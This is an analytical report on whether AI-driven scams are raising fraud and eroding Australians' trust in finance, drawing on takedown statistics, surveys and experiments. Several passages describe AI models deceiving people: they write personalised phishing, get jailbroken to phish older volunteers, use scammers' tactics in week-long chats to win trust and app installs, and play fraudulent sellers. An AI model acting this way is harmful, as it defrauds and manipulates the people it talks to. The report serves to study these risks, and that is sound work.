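The number of scam websites and advertisements that ASIC removes has grown much faster than losses. In the 2025 calendar year, ASIC coordinated the removal of 11,964 phishing and investment scam websites, up from 6,270 in the previous 12 months. In the year to June 2026, ASIC reported removing more than 19,400 items, a rise of 182% from 6,915 the year before.

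Adding the 11,964 and 19,400 removals together would count July to December 2025 twice, because both periods include those six months. The totals also differ in scope, since the 19,400 includes advertisements and the 11,964 covers only websites. ASIC reported the removal of more than 1,100 social media advertisements separately from the 11,964.

ASIC says it has removed more than 33,400 items since the service began in mid-2023. Subtracting the two later years from that total leaves about 7,100 for the first:

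| Year to June | Items removed |
|---|---|
| 2024 | about 7,100 |
| 2025 | 6,915 |
| 2026 | more than 19,400 |

The number of removals was flat for two years, while AI tools improved a great deal, and then nearly tripled. In August 2025, early in the third year, ASIC announced that it was extending the service to social media advertisements. Some of the growth came before this extension. The Nightly's *ASIC shutting down 130 investment scam websites a week* reported 2,460 removals in a half-year, probably the second half of 2024. If so, ASIC removed about 4,500 items in the next six months.

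The extension to advertisements explains only part of the jump. For the latest year, ASIC listed 7,051 fake investment platforms, 5,476 phishing links and 3,106 cryptocurrency scams. These total 15,633, leaving almost 3,800 other items that probably include most of the advertisements. The remainder a year earlier, estimated from ASIC's growth rates, was only a few hundred. Growth in the remainder therefore accounts for a little over a quarter of the overall increase, and removals in the three listed categories more than doubled.

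That doubling could come from more scams, more searching or both, since more searching can find more scams even if their number hasn't grown. ASIC arranged a longer-term contract for its takedown service in 2025, and the National Anti-Scam Centre sent it more than 2,400 suspect web addresses that year.

The centre also had more than 7,500 scam web addresses taken down in all of 2025, then 5,834 scam websites in the first three months of 2026. Reported losses fell in those same three months. The centre had been introducing automated tools that would let it assess more than 60,000 websites a month, which is a more likely reason for the increase in takedowns than a sudden tripling of scams.

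Takedowns may lead scammers to build more sites. ASIC found in 2025 that scammers were using templates and ready-made chatbots to launch convincing sites within minutes. If a gang replaces a site that ASIC has removed, and ASIC removes the replacement too, the count rises by two, although the gang may not have found any new victims. AI could make replacement sites even cheaper. The rising count is good evidence that scam websites are plentiful and that ASIC is finding more of them, but it doesn't reliably measure how much fraud has increased.

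### No column for AI

None of these official series records whether a scammer used AI. The centre's annual report sorts scams by type, contact method, payment method and the victim's background. It gives AI as one possible reason Scamwatch received 19.6% fewer reports in 2025, since better fakes may be harder for people to recognise and report. Other possible reasons include better blocking, a wider choice of places to report and people growing tired of reporting. The AI explanation is reasonable, but AI could have explained a rise in reports equally well, so the number of reports is weak evidence of AI's effect on scams.

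Asking victims whether scammers used AI would help only a little, because victims may not know. Someone who paid after watching a video of Anthony Albanese will probably realise later that the video was fake, but is less likely to know whether a person or a chatbot wrote the emails that followed. Someone who sent money after hearing a cloned voice may still believe they spoke to a real person.

People reported losing $7.4 million to Scamwatch in the year to June 2026 through scams that impersonated the most commonly copied public figures. This is the closest official figure to a measure of deepfake losses, and is equivalent to about 2% of all losses reported to Scamwatch in 2025. It includes scams that used only a stolen photograph, and omits losses where the victim didn't mention the public figure who was impersonated.

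## Experiments on whether AI makes deception more effective or cheaper

In an experiment, the researcher decides who gets an AI-made message and who gets an ordinary one, so a large enough difference in how the two groups respond is probably due to AI. Neither the documented cases nor the loss figures allow that comparison. Most of the experiments test one step of a scam, such as whether someone clicks a link or recognises a cloned voice, and none involves taking anyone's savings.

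### Phishing emails

Researchers usually test this by sending people phishing emails with harmless links and counting the clicks. Fred Heiding, a researcher at Harvard, has run several of these experiments. The first, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023), had 112 participants. Between 30% and 44% clicked on emails written by GPT-4, an OpenAI model, compared with 19% to 28% for generic phishing emails. But emails people designed using a set of rules for exploiting readers' habits got 69% to 79%, so AI was still much less effective than a skilled human.

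A year later the gap seemed to have closed. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) randomly divided 101 people, recruited mainly through universities, into four groups. The participants thought they had signed up for targeted marketing. The share who clicked was 12% for an adapted spam email, 54% for an email written by human experts, 54% for emails that AI researched and wrote by itself, and 56% for AI emails that a person could correct.

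With about 25 people in each group, AI could have been 20 points better or worse than the experts without the study detecting it. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI looked up each person and wrote to them individually. The result therefore shows that tailored AI emails can do about as well as one good general email, a weaker result than matching an expert who tailors each message. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same click rates for the same number of people, so it is a journal version of this study and not a replication.

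The best evidence now comes from a much larger field experiment. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent phishing emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. Some emails were generic and others were personalised, using what a web search turned up about the recipient:

| Type of email | People sent it | Clicked |
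|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a person | 100 | 24.2% |

Having AI write a generic email made almost no difference. According to Czybik and colleagues, *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier comparison across roughly 9,000 university employees, also found that AI-written emails could match human-written ones. Personalisation made more difference, and a senior researcher with expertise in phishing did it better than the AI, using the same information and spending seven minutes on each target.

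Czybik and colleagues say that AI personalisation almost tripled the click rate, but this probably overstates the gain. Employees with no public information could only get generic emails, and they were less likely than other employees to click on them. Among employees who did have public information, about 6% on average clicked on generic emails, and AI personalisation multiplied that rate by about 1.7.

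*AI Goes Phishing*, a summary by BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where some of the team work, suggests that the true effect is larger, because the team tested simple models on people who had received security training and knew a test was coming. But the university let the emails past its spam filter, which would have made the click rates higher than a real attacker could expect.

More information about a target did not always help. The third of targets with the most public information clicked on only 6.3% of the personalised AI emails, about half the rate of the others. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that flawed details may be one reason. In that study, AI wrote phishing emails to 180 American workers using four levels of detail about each person's job, and the workers rated them. Each extra level raised the average rating by 2.4 points out of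 100 and the odds of a worker saying they would click by 28%, so going from the lowest level to the highest would roughly double the odds. But workers grew suspicious when a detail was wrong or vague, and a model with more material has more chances to get something wrong. The workers knew that the emails were fake, so their answers are a poor guide to how they would respond to real phishing emails.

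Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 of the volunteers (11%) clicked. That is about 4.5% of the emails, close to the rate for generic emails at the German university. No volunteers received human-written emails for comparison, so the study shows that AI-written phishing can fool some older people, but not that it fools more of them than ordinary phishing does.

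### Cloned voices and fake videos

Court told the forum that it had become very difficult to tell whether something was a fraud. Experiments on this measure both the share of fakes that people catch and the share of genuine items that they wrongly reject. Someone with no skill can catch every fake by calling every recording fake, but will also reject every genuine one. The gap between the two shares therefore shows whether people can tell the difference.

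In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed muted five-second clips of people speaking to an estimated 118 students. The students correctly identified 52.6% of the clips made with recent video generators as fake and wrongly rejected only 24.0% of the real clips, so they could spot something wrong in many of the fakes. The researchers describe the 52.6% as near chance, but students who saw no difference would have called only about 24% of the fakes fake. They called clips from the hardest generator fake 25.2% of the time, about the same rate as for real clips, so they couldn't tell those from real footage.

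| Study | Material | Fakes caught | Genuine items rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shykula and colleagues | Older deepfake videos | 74.5% | 24.5% |
| Shykula and colleagues | Recent AI videos | 52.6% | 24.0% |
| Barrington and colleagues | Cloned voices | 60.8% | 32.6% |
| Müller and Choong, 2021 test | AI speech | 72.9% | 27.3% |
| Müller and Choong, 2026 test | AI speech | 71.2% | 35.9% |

The voice clone figures come from *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, for which Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned 220 voices with a commercial service. They asked 300 people whether single recordings were real or AI. They also played pairs of recordings to another 304 people, who did not know that AI was involved, and asked whether both came from the same person. When one was a real voice and the other its clone, listeners said yes about 80% of the time. When the voices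 belonged to two different people who sounded alike, the typical listener said yes 11% of the time.

The second test is closer to a phone scam, where the victim wonders who is calling and may never think of AI. But the listeners heard strangers' voices, and a mother might do better or worse with her own son's. Most of the clips were only a few seconds long, and in the first test people did better with longer ones.

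In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) repeated a 2021 test as an online game, with 1,768 players and fakes from 138 speech systems. Players caught almost as many fakes as in 2021 but rejected more real recordings. Müller and Choong conclude that people increasingly distrust real speech. That is plausible, but the two tests used different fakes, and some of the real recordings in the 2026 test came from newer collections that may be harder to judge. Players also lost nothing by rejecting a real voice, while someone who hangs up on their bank may miss a real fraud alert.

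Although the overall figure for fakes was stable, detection varied with the system that made them. Players caught 61.3% of fakes from commercial services, compared with about 75% from one older type of system. Anyone can easily use the commercial services, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to how detectable a scammer's fake voices would be.

Rejecting genuine items matters more when fakes are rare. Suppose someone gets 1,000 calls and ten use a cloned voice. If they judged the calls as accurately as Barrington's listeners judged recordings, they would catch six of the ten clones and reject about 323 of the 990 real callers. More than 98% of the rejected callers would be genuine. Mistakes of this kind would produce a chilling effect, though people are surely less suspicious on an ordinary day than in a test where half the recordings are fake.

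Reviews of earlier work find much the same weakness, though accuracy varies widely. Müller and Choong cite a 2024 analysis that pooled 56 studies with more than 86,000 participants and found accuracy of 55.5% overall and 62% for audio. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviewed nine studies of fake face photographs and found that untrained people often did little better than chance when the fakes were good. *Is this real?* reported accuracy of 58% to 89% across studies of video. Much of this variation is probably due to which fakes the researchers chose, so no single percentage describes how well people detect deepfakes.

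*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) played 22 people the opening seconds of scam calls, read by humans or by AI, and they did worse than chance at telling which were which. The result is weak because the study used so few people and only eight clips of each kind, but it is consistent with the larger studies. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, listeners also tended to call cloned voices human.

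People who feel sure that a caller is genuine have little reason to hang up and check, but their confidence may not be a reliable guide either. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), participants were less accurate on deepfake videos than on real ones but just as sure of their answers.

### A week of conversation

Romance scams, and many investment scams, depend on weeks of friendly messages. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could do this messaging. Twenty-two participants chatted by text with two strangers for seven days, supposedly for a study of how people form relationships online. One stranger was a person and the other was an AI posing as one. Both used scammers' tactics to try to build a friendship, and on the last day each asked the participant to install a harmless app.

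Ten of the 22 participants (46%) installed the AI's app, and four (18%) installed the person's. They also gave the AI higher scores for trust, a difference that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if they trusted both equally. They sent the AI most of their messages, and one called it a very good listener. Some briefly suspected that it was AI, but nearly all who voiced a doubt accepted its excuses.

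This is the most worrying result of these experiments because it tests the slow building of trust that precedes the largest losses. But the AI and the human would have tied if three more people had installed the human's app and three fewer the AI's. The AI offered a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, so some participants may have simply preferred one of the apps. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who are unlikely to be as good at building trust as someone who has run romance scams for years. The researchers also asked participants to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a real target can stop replying at any time.

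A later study, *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), examined scams in which an online seller takes payment for goods that never arrive. AI models played both the seller and the buyer. The results can show whether a model can and will run such a scam, but not how many people would pay, because a simulated buyer has no money to lose.

### Persuasion and cost

AI could increase fraud without fooling a larger share of people if it lets scammers approach many more of them for the same money. In the German university experiment, AI was much worse than a person at personalising emails but cost only about three US cents per email. For a low-wage scammer, Heiding and colleagues used the average Russian wage of US$5.47 an hour. At seven minutes per email, that would pay for eight or nine human-written emails, which would get about two clicks. The same money would pay for about 180 AI emails, which would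 get about 18 clicks.

In 2024 Heiding and colleagues also estimated how the lower cost affects a phisher's profits. In their model, an attack is worthwhile when its expected cost is less than its expected takings, which are the chance of a click times the chance that a click leads to money times the amount taken. They assumed 2.35% of clicks lead to money and a successful attack brings in US$136. An email from either an expert or the AI then earns about US$1.70 on average, since the two had nearly the same click rate. The expert's email takes half an hour to prepare, which costs about US$2.70 at the Russian wage, so it loses money. The AI's email costs about 14 cents, including a minute of someone's time, so it makes a profit.

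The 2.35% comes from legitimate online marketing, because the researchers had no credible figure for crime. They also left out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and their profit per email doesn't include the cost of building the AI tool. They estimated that a criminal would need to target about 10,000 people to recover that cost, or about 54,000 if only 0.6% of clicks led to money, which is a large number for one person but not for a gang.

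An invented example shows the effect of cost more simply. Suppose a scammer has $10,000 to spend on approaches and 1% of the people approached pay. AI then cuts the cost of an approach tenfold and leaves the success rate unchanged:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one approach | $5.00 | $0.50 |
| Approaches for $10,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| People who pay | 20 | 200 |
| Least a victim must pay for the scam to break even | $500 | $50 |

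The last row is the cost of an approach divided by the success rate. At $5 an approach and one success in a hundred, each victim costs the scammer $500, so anyone likely to lose less than that isn't worth targeting. At 50 cents an approach, each victim costs $50, so someone with $60 to lose becomes a target. The same spending gets the scammer ten times as many victims, even though the messages are no more convincing. The fall in Scamwatch's median loss in 2025 is consistent with smaller losses spread over more people, but it is weak evidence because the median mostly reflects shopping scams.

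In practice the gain would be smaller than tenfold. The scammer may run out of good targets, and filters and banks may detect 20,000 approaches sooner than 2,000. Approaches are also only part of the cost of a scam. If the scammer in the example also spends $200 per victim on a skilled salesperson and on laundering the money, the break-even payment falls from $700 to $250, so the gain is a little under threefold.

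People who have worked in scam compounds describe a similar split. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 of them and examined one operation of about 300 staff in Myanmar, where 87% did the early work of finding targets and gaining their trust, the work AI could most easily take over. Senior staff handled the final stage, when victims hand over large sums, and the researchers expect people to keep running that stage.

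All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said their operations used AI, mostly to translate messages, polish them or draft replies. But insiders said trafficked workers were still cheaper than using AI to run the conversations. AI was making those gangs' existing workers more productive but had not yet brought the kind of saving in the example. That could change as AI gets cheaper or police close the compounds.

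### From the laboratory to a real loss

People who click on a phishing link may not lose money, because a bank can still block the payment, and none of the experiments includes a bank. One of the older volunteers who clicked in California, a retired doctor aged 85, told Heiding and Lermen that he had recently come close to losing money to a real phishing scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

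The stakes are also much lower in an experiment. Installing a free app for a friendly stranger takes a minute, and the app is easy to delete. People may think harder before they move their superannuation, in which case the experiments would overstate the danger. But a scammer can also frighten or rush a victim, and *Can You Tell It's AI?* notes that this pressure could make fakes harder to spot than in a quiet online test.

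Most detection tests also tell people that some of the items are fake. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026) points out that people get no such warning in real life, and that they also judge a recording by where it appears and what it asks them to do. A flawless deepfake of a politician might still fail to convince people because he is recommending a trading bot. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* used a more realistic design, in which two groups watched five videos without any warning. Only one group's videos included a deepfake, and the researchers asked both groups whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary. This measures whether people become suspicious unprompted, which a scam victim has to do before any detection skill can help.

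Repeated exposure could make deception more or less effective. In 2024, similar generic emails got clicks from 5.3% and 7.0% of the staff who received them at the German university, compared with about 4% in the later experiment. Czybik and colleagues think that staff may have learned to recognise them, though more people may also have been on holiday. Players in the listening game, who were given the answer after every round, improved from 67% accuracy in their first five rounds to 71% after 15. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, short training did not help listeners tell real speech from fake, although their brain responses to the two changed.

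People may learn to spot scams, but they also receive more of them when scams are cheaper to send. If someone has a 4% chance of clicking on each scam email, and 20 arrive, the chance of at least one click is about 56%. That figure overstates the risk because it assumes each click is independent of the others, when some people hardly ever click and others learn after their first mistake. To measure the overstatement, researchers would have to send the same people dozens of scams over many months, and none of these experiments did.

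## Surveys of exposure to scams, worry and trust

Most people who encounter a scam ignore it and tell nobody, so they don't appear in the loss figures. Surveys are needed to find out how many of these people there are and whether fear of scams has changed how they bank, shop or invest.

### How many people meet scams

The Australian Bureau of Statistics runs the most reliable survey, because it picks people at random instead of taking volunteers. Interviewers phone households that have just finished the monthly labour force survey and question one person aged 15 or over (*Personal Fraud methodology*, 2023). They reached 23,949 people in 2021–22. The latest fraud survey was probably about as large, since a crime survey that the bureau ran the same way in 2024–25 had 25,368 respondents (*Crime victimisation methodology*, 2026).

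In that survey, 2.7% of people, or about 600,000, had experienced a scam in the previous 12 months, compared with 3.1% a year earlier, according to the bureau's *1 in 7 Australians experienced personal fraud* (2026). *Personal Fraud* (2023) reported rates of 3.6% in 2020–21 and 2.7% in 2021–22, and *Personal Fraud* (2024) reported 2.5% in 2022–23. People counted as having experienced a scam had responded to it by asking for more information, opening a link, or handing over details or money, and many of them lost nothing.

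The highest of these rates came before ChatGPT was released, and the latest fall was mostly in phishing, the kind of scam a chatbot can most easily write. This is fairly good evidence that, when the interviews ended in mid-2025, AI had not greatly increased the number of people who fell for scams. It doesn't show whether each victim lost more, or what happened in the 17 months before Court spoke.

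The bureau separately measured exposure, counting people who had read, watched or listened to an unsolicited scam approach, whether or not they responded. Exposure rose from 55% in 2020–21 to 65% in 2021–22, mainly because scam texts reached twice as many people. Over the same period, the share of exposed people who responded fell from about 6.5% to 4.2%. The bureau's next two annual releases gave no exposure rate, so there is no comparable figure for the period after criminals gained access to chatbots.

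The bureau also warns that people may not know they have encountered a scam, or even responded to one. More convincing fakes could therefore make the reported rates too low, although people who lose their savings will usually find out eventually.

In *Cybercrime in Australia 2025*, a report on another large survey, Voce and Morgan (2026) of the Australian Institute of Criminology found that 11.1% of adults had been victims of online fraud or scams in the past year. This was up from 9.7%, after adjusting for differences between the two years' samples. The increase was among men and people aged 25 to 49. The 10,593 respondents had joined online panels that reward people for completing surveys.

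Timing may explain part of the disagreement, since the year Voce and Morgan asked about was, on average, about six months later than the bureau's. The surveys also differ on who the victims are. In the bureau's *Personal Fraud* (2025), people aged 15 to 24 were the least likely to experience a scam, while in Voce and Morgan's survey the youngest adults were the most likely. Young people who join paid online panels may spend more time online than others their age, or they may count more things as scams.

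Organisations with something to sell or a cause to promote tend to publish even higher figures. auDA's *2026 Digital Lives of Australians report* (2026), from the body that runs Australia's .au web addresses, reported that almost 12% of consumers had lost money to online scams in 2025. National Seniors Australia's *New NSA research about online scams* reported that 30.4% of older people had at some point lost money or had their identity misused. Mitchell (2026), in *Australians fear identity theft as online fraud rises*, cited a figure of 56% from Experian, a credit reporting company.

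| Survey | What people said had happened | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Bureau of Statistics | Responded to a scam in the past year | 2.7% |
| Voce and Morgan | Victim of online fraud or a scam in the past year | 11.1% |
| auDA | Lost money to an online scam in 2025 | Almost 12% |
| National Seniors Australia | Ever lost money or had identity misused online | 30.4% |
| Mitchell, on Experian's survey | Experienced online fraud or identity theft | 56% |

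Some of this spread arises because the surveys ask about different periods, and more people have been defrauded at some time in their lives than in the past year. That doesn't explain why four times as many people lost money in auDA's survey as responded to a scam at all in the bureau's. The bureau's random sample is the better guide to how common scams are. The other surveys are more useful for tracking changes from year to year, as long as their questions and way of finding respondents stay the same.

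### Asking people whether a scam used AI

A quarter of Australians over 50 say they have experienced an AI-related scam, most often an AI-generated email or message. Bolivar reports the figure in *Older Australians face rising scam losses as AI fuels fraud*, citing an online survey of more than 1,200 people in September 2025 for the insurance brand Australian Seniors.

Respondents probably could not know who or what wrote a scam message. People used to look for bad spelling as a sign of a scam, so they may now take good spelling as a sign of AI, even though many criminals have always been able to spell.

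The error could be large. If people over 50 were no better at recognising AI scams than Barrington's listeners were at telling cloned voices from real ones, about a third of them would report an AI scam even if no scammer had used AI, and about 61% would if every scammer had used it. The survey's 25% is below both figures and probably reflects how readily people suspect AI more than how often scammers use it.

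The same survey asked about AI-generated pictures, videos and news articles in general. About 38% of respondents said they had seen some that they first took to be real, and 31% were unsure whether they had. The 38% excludes people who never found out that the material was fake.

Voce and Morgan avoid a similar problem with malware, harmful software that many people could not identify by name. They ask about signs a person would notice, such as files going missing. Researchers could likewise ask respondents to a scam survey whether a celebrity appeared in a video or a caller sounded like a relative. The answers would at least identify cases where AI use is likely.

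### Worry and trust

Experian found that 90% of Australians were concerned about identity theft online, according to Mitchell. Because nearly everyone is worried, worry is a poor predictor of who will change their behaviour. In Voce and Morgan's survey, about 83% of people used online banking or other online financial services at least weekly. If both figures are right for the same population, at least 73% of people are worried about identity theft and still use these services every week.

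CommBank's *Why scams still succeed* reported that 30% of scam victims said they had suspected a scam but gone ahead. The figure comes from a survey and experiment with 3,157 Australians in January 2026.

Court's concern was trust in the financial system. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner's *Australian Community Attitudes to Privacy Survey 2026* (2026) asked 1,504 people in March how trustworthy they thought different organisations were:

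| Share who find them trustworthy | 2020 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial institutions | 50% | 61% | 59% |
| Insurance companies | 35% | 40% | 28% |
| Technology companies | 21% | 39% | 17% |
| Retailers | 24% | 30% | 10% |
| Social media companies | 11% | 14% | 3% |
| AI companies | Not asked | Not asked | 4% |

Trust in technology companies has more than halved since 2023, but it was almost as low in 2020, before the current AI tools existed. Trust in financial institutions, which matters most for Court's argument, has barely changed since 2023 and is higher than in 2020. If AI-fuelled fraud were already destroying confidence in banks, a fall in this trust would be one expected sign.

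It might not appear clearly, because the question was about how organisations protect and use personal information. A person could trust a bank with their address and still doubt that a caller is from the bank. Data protection and scams are connected, though. Among people whose data had been in a breach and who were asked about the harm, 62% reported more scams and spam, up from 52% in 2023.

People may also keep using services they distrust. In the same survey, 52% of people said they accepted sharing their information because they might otherwise miss out on essential services or opportunities.

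### What people say they avoid

Surveys that ask people directly whether they avoid things online find that many do. Comms Room's *67% of Australians now avoid online activities to stay safe* took its 67% figure from auDA's previous annual survey of 2,000 consumers. But "certain online activities" could mean anything from investing to opening strange attachments, and it is sensible to avoid strange attachments. In the 2026 edition, 83% of consumers said they could not imagine life without the internet, about the same as the year before.

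PayPal (2024) found that 87% of Australians avoided calls from unknown numbers because they feared scams. This makes it harder for honest callers to reach people, but those who don't answer may lose very little if the caller can leave a message.

PayPal's most useful figure is that about 15% of people had missed a genuine payment because they mistook the notice or reminder for a scam. This is close to the chilling effect Court described. However, a missed bill is usually just paid late, and a survey from July 2024 cannot show whether the problem has grown with AI.

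Voce and Morgan asked victims of any type of cybercrime how it had affected them. About 12.4% were less confident using the internet for personal affairs such as banking and shopping, and 16.2% found it harder to know what information to trust. The victims who lost confidence made up about 5.5% of all respondents. The share of victims reporting practical effects of this kind hardly changed between 2024 and 2025.

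People who have never been victims may also hold back. In New Zealand, the Otago Daily Times article *Scam fears deter online banking use* reported research by the bank BNZ in which one in four people over 65 were hesitant to go online because of scams. Hesitant people may still go online, so this finding doesn't show that they stopped.

### What people do

Voce and Morgan also asked how often people did various things online, without asking why. That makes their answers a better test of avoidance, though people may still misremember:

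| Done daily or weekly | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Online banking and other financial activities | 82.4% | 83.2% |
| Buying from online stores | 26.3% | 25.7% |
| Buying from online marketplaces | 17.8% | 16.3% |
| Using dating sites or apps | 9.8% | 8.4% |

The changes for banking and online stores are small enough to be due to chance. The falls for marketplaces and dating apps, where people deal with strangers, are probably real. They could reflect a limited chilling effect, in which people keep using their bank but avoid sellers they don't know. They could also reflect thrift or boredom, and dating app use had risen the year before.

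People were mostly taking less care, which is not what we would expect if fear were driving these changes. The share who avoided links from senders they weren't sure about fell from 67.1% to 64.8%, and the share who used different passwords for important accounts fell from 50.9% to 47.7%. Voce and Morgan suggest that better blocking may mean people receive fewer suspicious links, which is plausible. Even so, these figures are hard to reconcile with people becoming too frightened to transact.

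The survey has a large gap in coverage because its respondents fill in online questionnaires for rewards. It misses anyone who has given up on the internet, such as a pensioner who now does all her banking at a branch. The measure also covers only frequent use, so someone who went from investing once a year to never would not affect it.

Card fraud is far more common than scams. About one in ten Australians experienced it in 2024–25, and the number of victims had doubled in a decade, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics. Australians still pay by card more often than they did ten years ago, probably in part because banks fully reimbursed 72% of the victims. People seem willing to tolerate a lot of fraud when someone else covers the loss, but victims of investment scams can rarely count on that.

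### More investors and more advice from chatbots

A chilling effect would probably cost households most in investing, which more Australians have been doing. ASX's *Australian Investor Study 2023* (2023), part of a series the stock exchange began in 1986, counted 10.2 million people who invested outside their own home and superannuation, as Penny (2023) reported in *Half of new investors are women, but gender gap is still prevalent*.

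More recent figures come from firms that sell investments. CommBank's *More Australians than ever are investing* (2026) drew on more than two million customers of CommSec, its share trading service, and found that trading had risen 27%. Women made up 42% of first-time investors, up from 36.3% two years earlier. Betashares' *80% of ETF investors plan to boost holdings in 2026* estimated that 2.7 million Australians used exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of investments and trade like shares. That was about 450,000 people, or 20%, more than a year earlier, so far more people must have started using these funds than stopped.

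Young people are also turning to AI for help with money. Professional Planner's *How AI use is reshaping financial advice consumption* (2026) reported research by McCrindle, a social research firm, in which 41% of Australians trusted AI to give financial advice. Generation Z, people now in their teens and twenties, trusted it most. Only 4% of Australians trusted AI companies with their personal information, so people apparently judge the quality of the advice separately from how the company handles their information. Coles's own surveys suggest that shoppers do much the same. Weckert told ASIC's forum that about 30% used ChatGPT or a price comparison site to plan their grocery shopping.

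None of this rules out withdrawal by particular groups. For example, half of a group of 600 younger people and half of a group of 400 older people might invest. If the share then rises to 60% among the younger people and falls to 42% among the older, the number of investors grows from 500 to 528, although about one in six of the older investors has left. A total can also rise more slowly than it would have without scams, and surveys of investors cannot include the people who would otherwise have joined.

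Counts of people or trades can also miss changes in the amount invested. CommBank reported that Generation Z traded more actively than baby boomers but held only 1.6% of its customers' wealth. If Generation Z doubled its holdings, a fall of less than 2% in other customers' holdings would cancel out the increase. A small withdrawal by older, richer customers could therefore outweigh a large rise in new accounts.

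*Sitting On The Sidelines*, published by the large fund manager Vanguard, found that nearly six in ten Australians held no shares or other common financial products outside standard superannuation funds. These non-investors named affordability most often as the barrier, and Vanguard also blamed limited confidence and understanding. Fear of scams could contribute to that lack of confidence, but so could never having learned how shares work. Two-thirds of non-investors either overestimated how much money they needed to start or didn't know.

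### Why sentiment indexes cannot settle it

Consumer sentiment indexes don't directly measure worry about scams. Pollsters typically ask people how their family finances are going, what they expect from the economy, and whether it is a good time to buy a large household item, but not whether they can tell a real bank from a fake one. A household could become very afraid of scams without changing its answers, and its answers could become gloomier for reasons unrelated to scams.

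The effect of interest rates would be much larger. The 2026 rises, totalling 1.25 percentage points, add about $7,500 a year to the interest on a $600,000 variable-rate mortgage. Bullock told the forum that the Reserve Bank raised rates to reduce demand, so weaker spending would partly mean the policy was working. She also mentioned wars and general uncertainty, including about AI, either of which could make people more pessimistic.

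Living costs can even push people towards places where they encounter scams. Comms Room reported that in auDA's earlier survey, 72% of Australians were using the internet to look for savings and 22% had started or expanded a side business. People short of money may take more chances with unfamiliar sellers, which would hide any fall in spending caused by worry about scams.

Earlier years don't help much, because reported scam losses peaked in 2022, the same year the Reserve Bank began raising rates sharply. Either could explain a low index that year. To separate the two effects, researchers need to compare people who faced the same interest rates and prices but different amounts of fraud, as they have done after some past frauds.

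## Why fraud can drive honest customers away: theory and past frauds

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) used the example of used cars to explain how cheats hurt honest sellers. The seller knows whether a car is a bad one, or "lemon", but the buyer doesn't. Suppose, using invented prices, that half the cars on sale are good ones worth $10,000 to a buyer and half are lemons worth $4,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay no more than the average, $7,000, so someone who wants at least $9,000 for a good car will keep it. Soon only lemons remain on the market, and good cars go unsold even though buyers would have paid enough for them if they could have identified them.

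Akerlof therefore argued that the cost of dishonesty includes both the money that cheated buyers lose and the loss from "driving legitimate business out of existence". Court's warning applies much the same argument to finance. Figures for scam losses leave out the second part of that cost.

Honest financial firms are more likely to leave the market because customers have become too expensive to find than because prices are too low. Suppose 1,000 callers offer people investments and ten of them are fake. If people hang up so often that half the honest callers give up, ten of the remaining 505 callers are fake. The share of fakes has risen from 1% to about 2% with no increase in scams, which gives people a reason to hang up even more often. AI could speed this up by making calls cheaper for scammers, though the superannuation bots show that it makes them cheaper for legal businesses too.

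When buyers can't inspect a seller, guarantees, brand names and licences give them a reason to trust it, which can keep the market going. But scammers can copy these signals, for example by using a bank's brand or another company's registration number. If customers stop believing the signals, honest firms lose their usual way of showing that they aren't scammers.

### How much suspicion it takes

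Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2008), in *Trusting the Stock Market*, worked out how afraid of fraud people must be before they stop investing. In a simplified version of their model, p is the chance that a person thinks an investment is a fraud, r is the return if it is honest, and L is the share of the money lost if it isn't. Someone who cares only about the average result should invest only if:

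(1 − p)r > pL

The left side is the honest return multiplied by the chance of getting it, and the right side is the loss multiplied by the chance of suffering it. Rearranging gives p < r/(r + L). If the return is 7% and fraud takes the whole investment, the limit is 0.07/1.07, or about 6.5%. A person who thinks one offer in 15 is fraudulent should therefore refuse all 15, even though 14 of them are honest.

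The original model compares shares returning 12% a year with government bonds returning 5%, roughly the American averages since the Second World War. A cheated investor also misses out on the bond interest, so the limit is slightly lower, at 6.25%.

The limit depends heavily on how much a victim loses:

| Honest return | Share lost to fraud | Belief in fraud at which people stop |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 100% | 6.5% |
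| 7% | 50% | 12.3% |
| 7% | 10% | 41.2% |
| 3% | 100% | 2.9% |

This fits Australians' tolerance of card fraud, since refunds keep L close to zero. In an investment scam with no refund, L can reach 100%, so much less suspicion is enough to put people off. Similarly, if a bank earns 2% a year on a loan and would lose 30% of it when the borrower does not exist, it should stop lending once it thinks more than about 6% of applicants are fake.

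Much smaller fears of fraud can matter when starting to invest takes effort or money. When Guiso and colleagues added a small entry cost to their model, the limit fell from 6.25% to 3%. Below that limit, fear raised the amount of wealth a person needed before investing was worthwhile, so it deterred small savers first. Believing there was a 1% chance of fraud doubled that amount, and a 2% chance multiplied it by almost five. People who still invested put about 15% of their money into shares if they believed there was a 2% chance of fraud, compared with 52% if they trusted the market completely.

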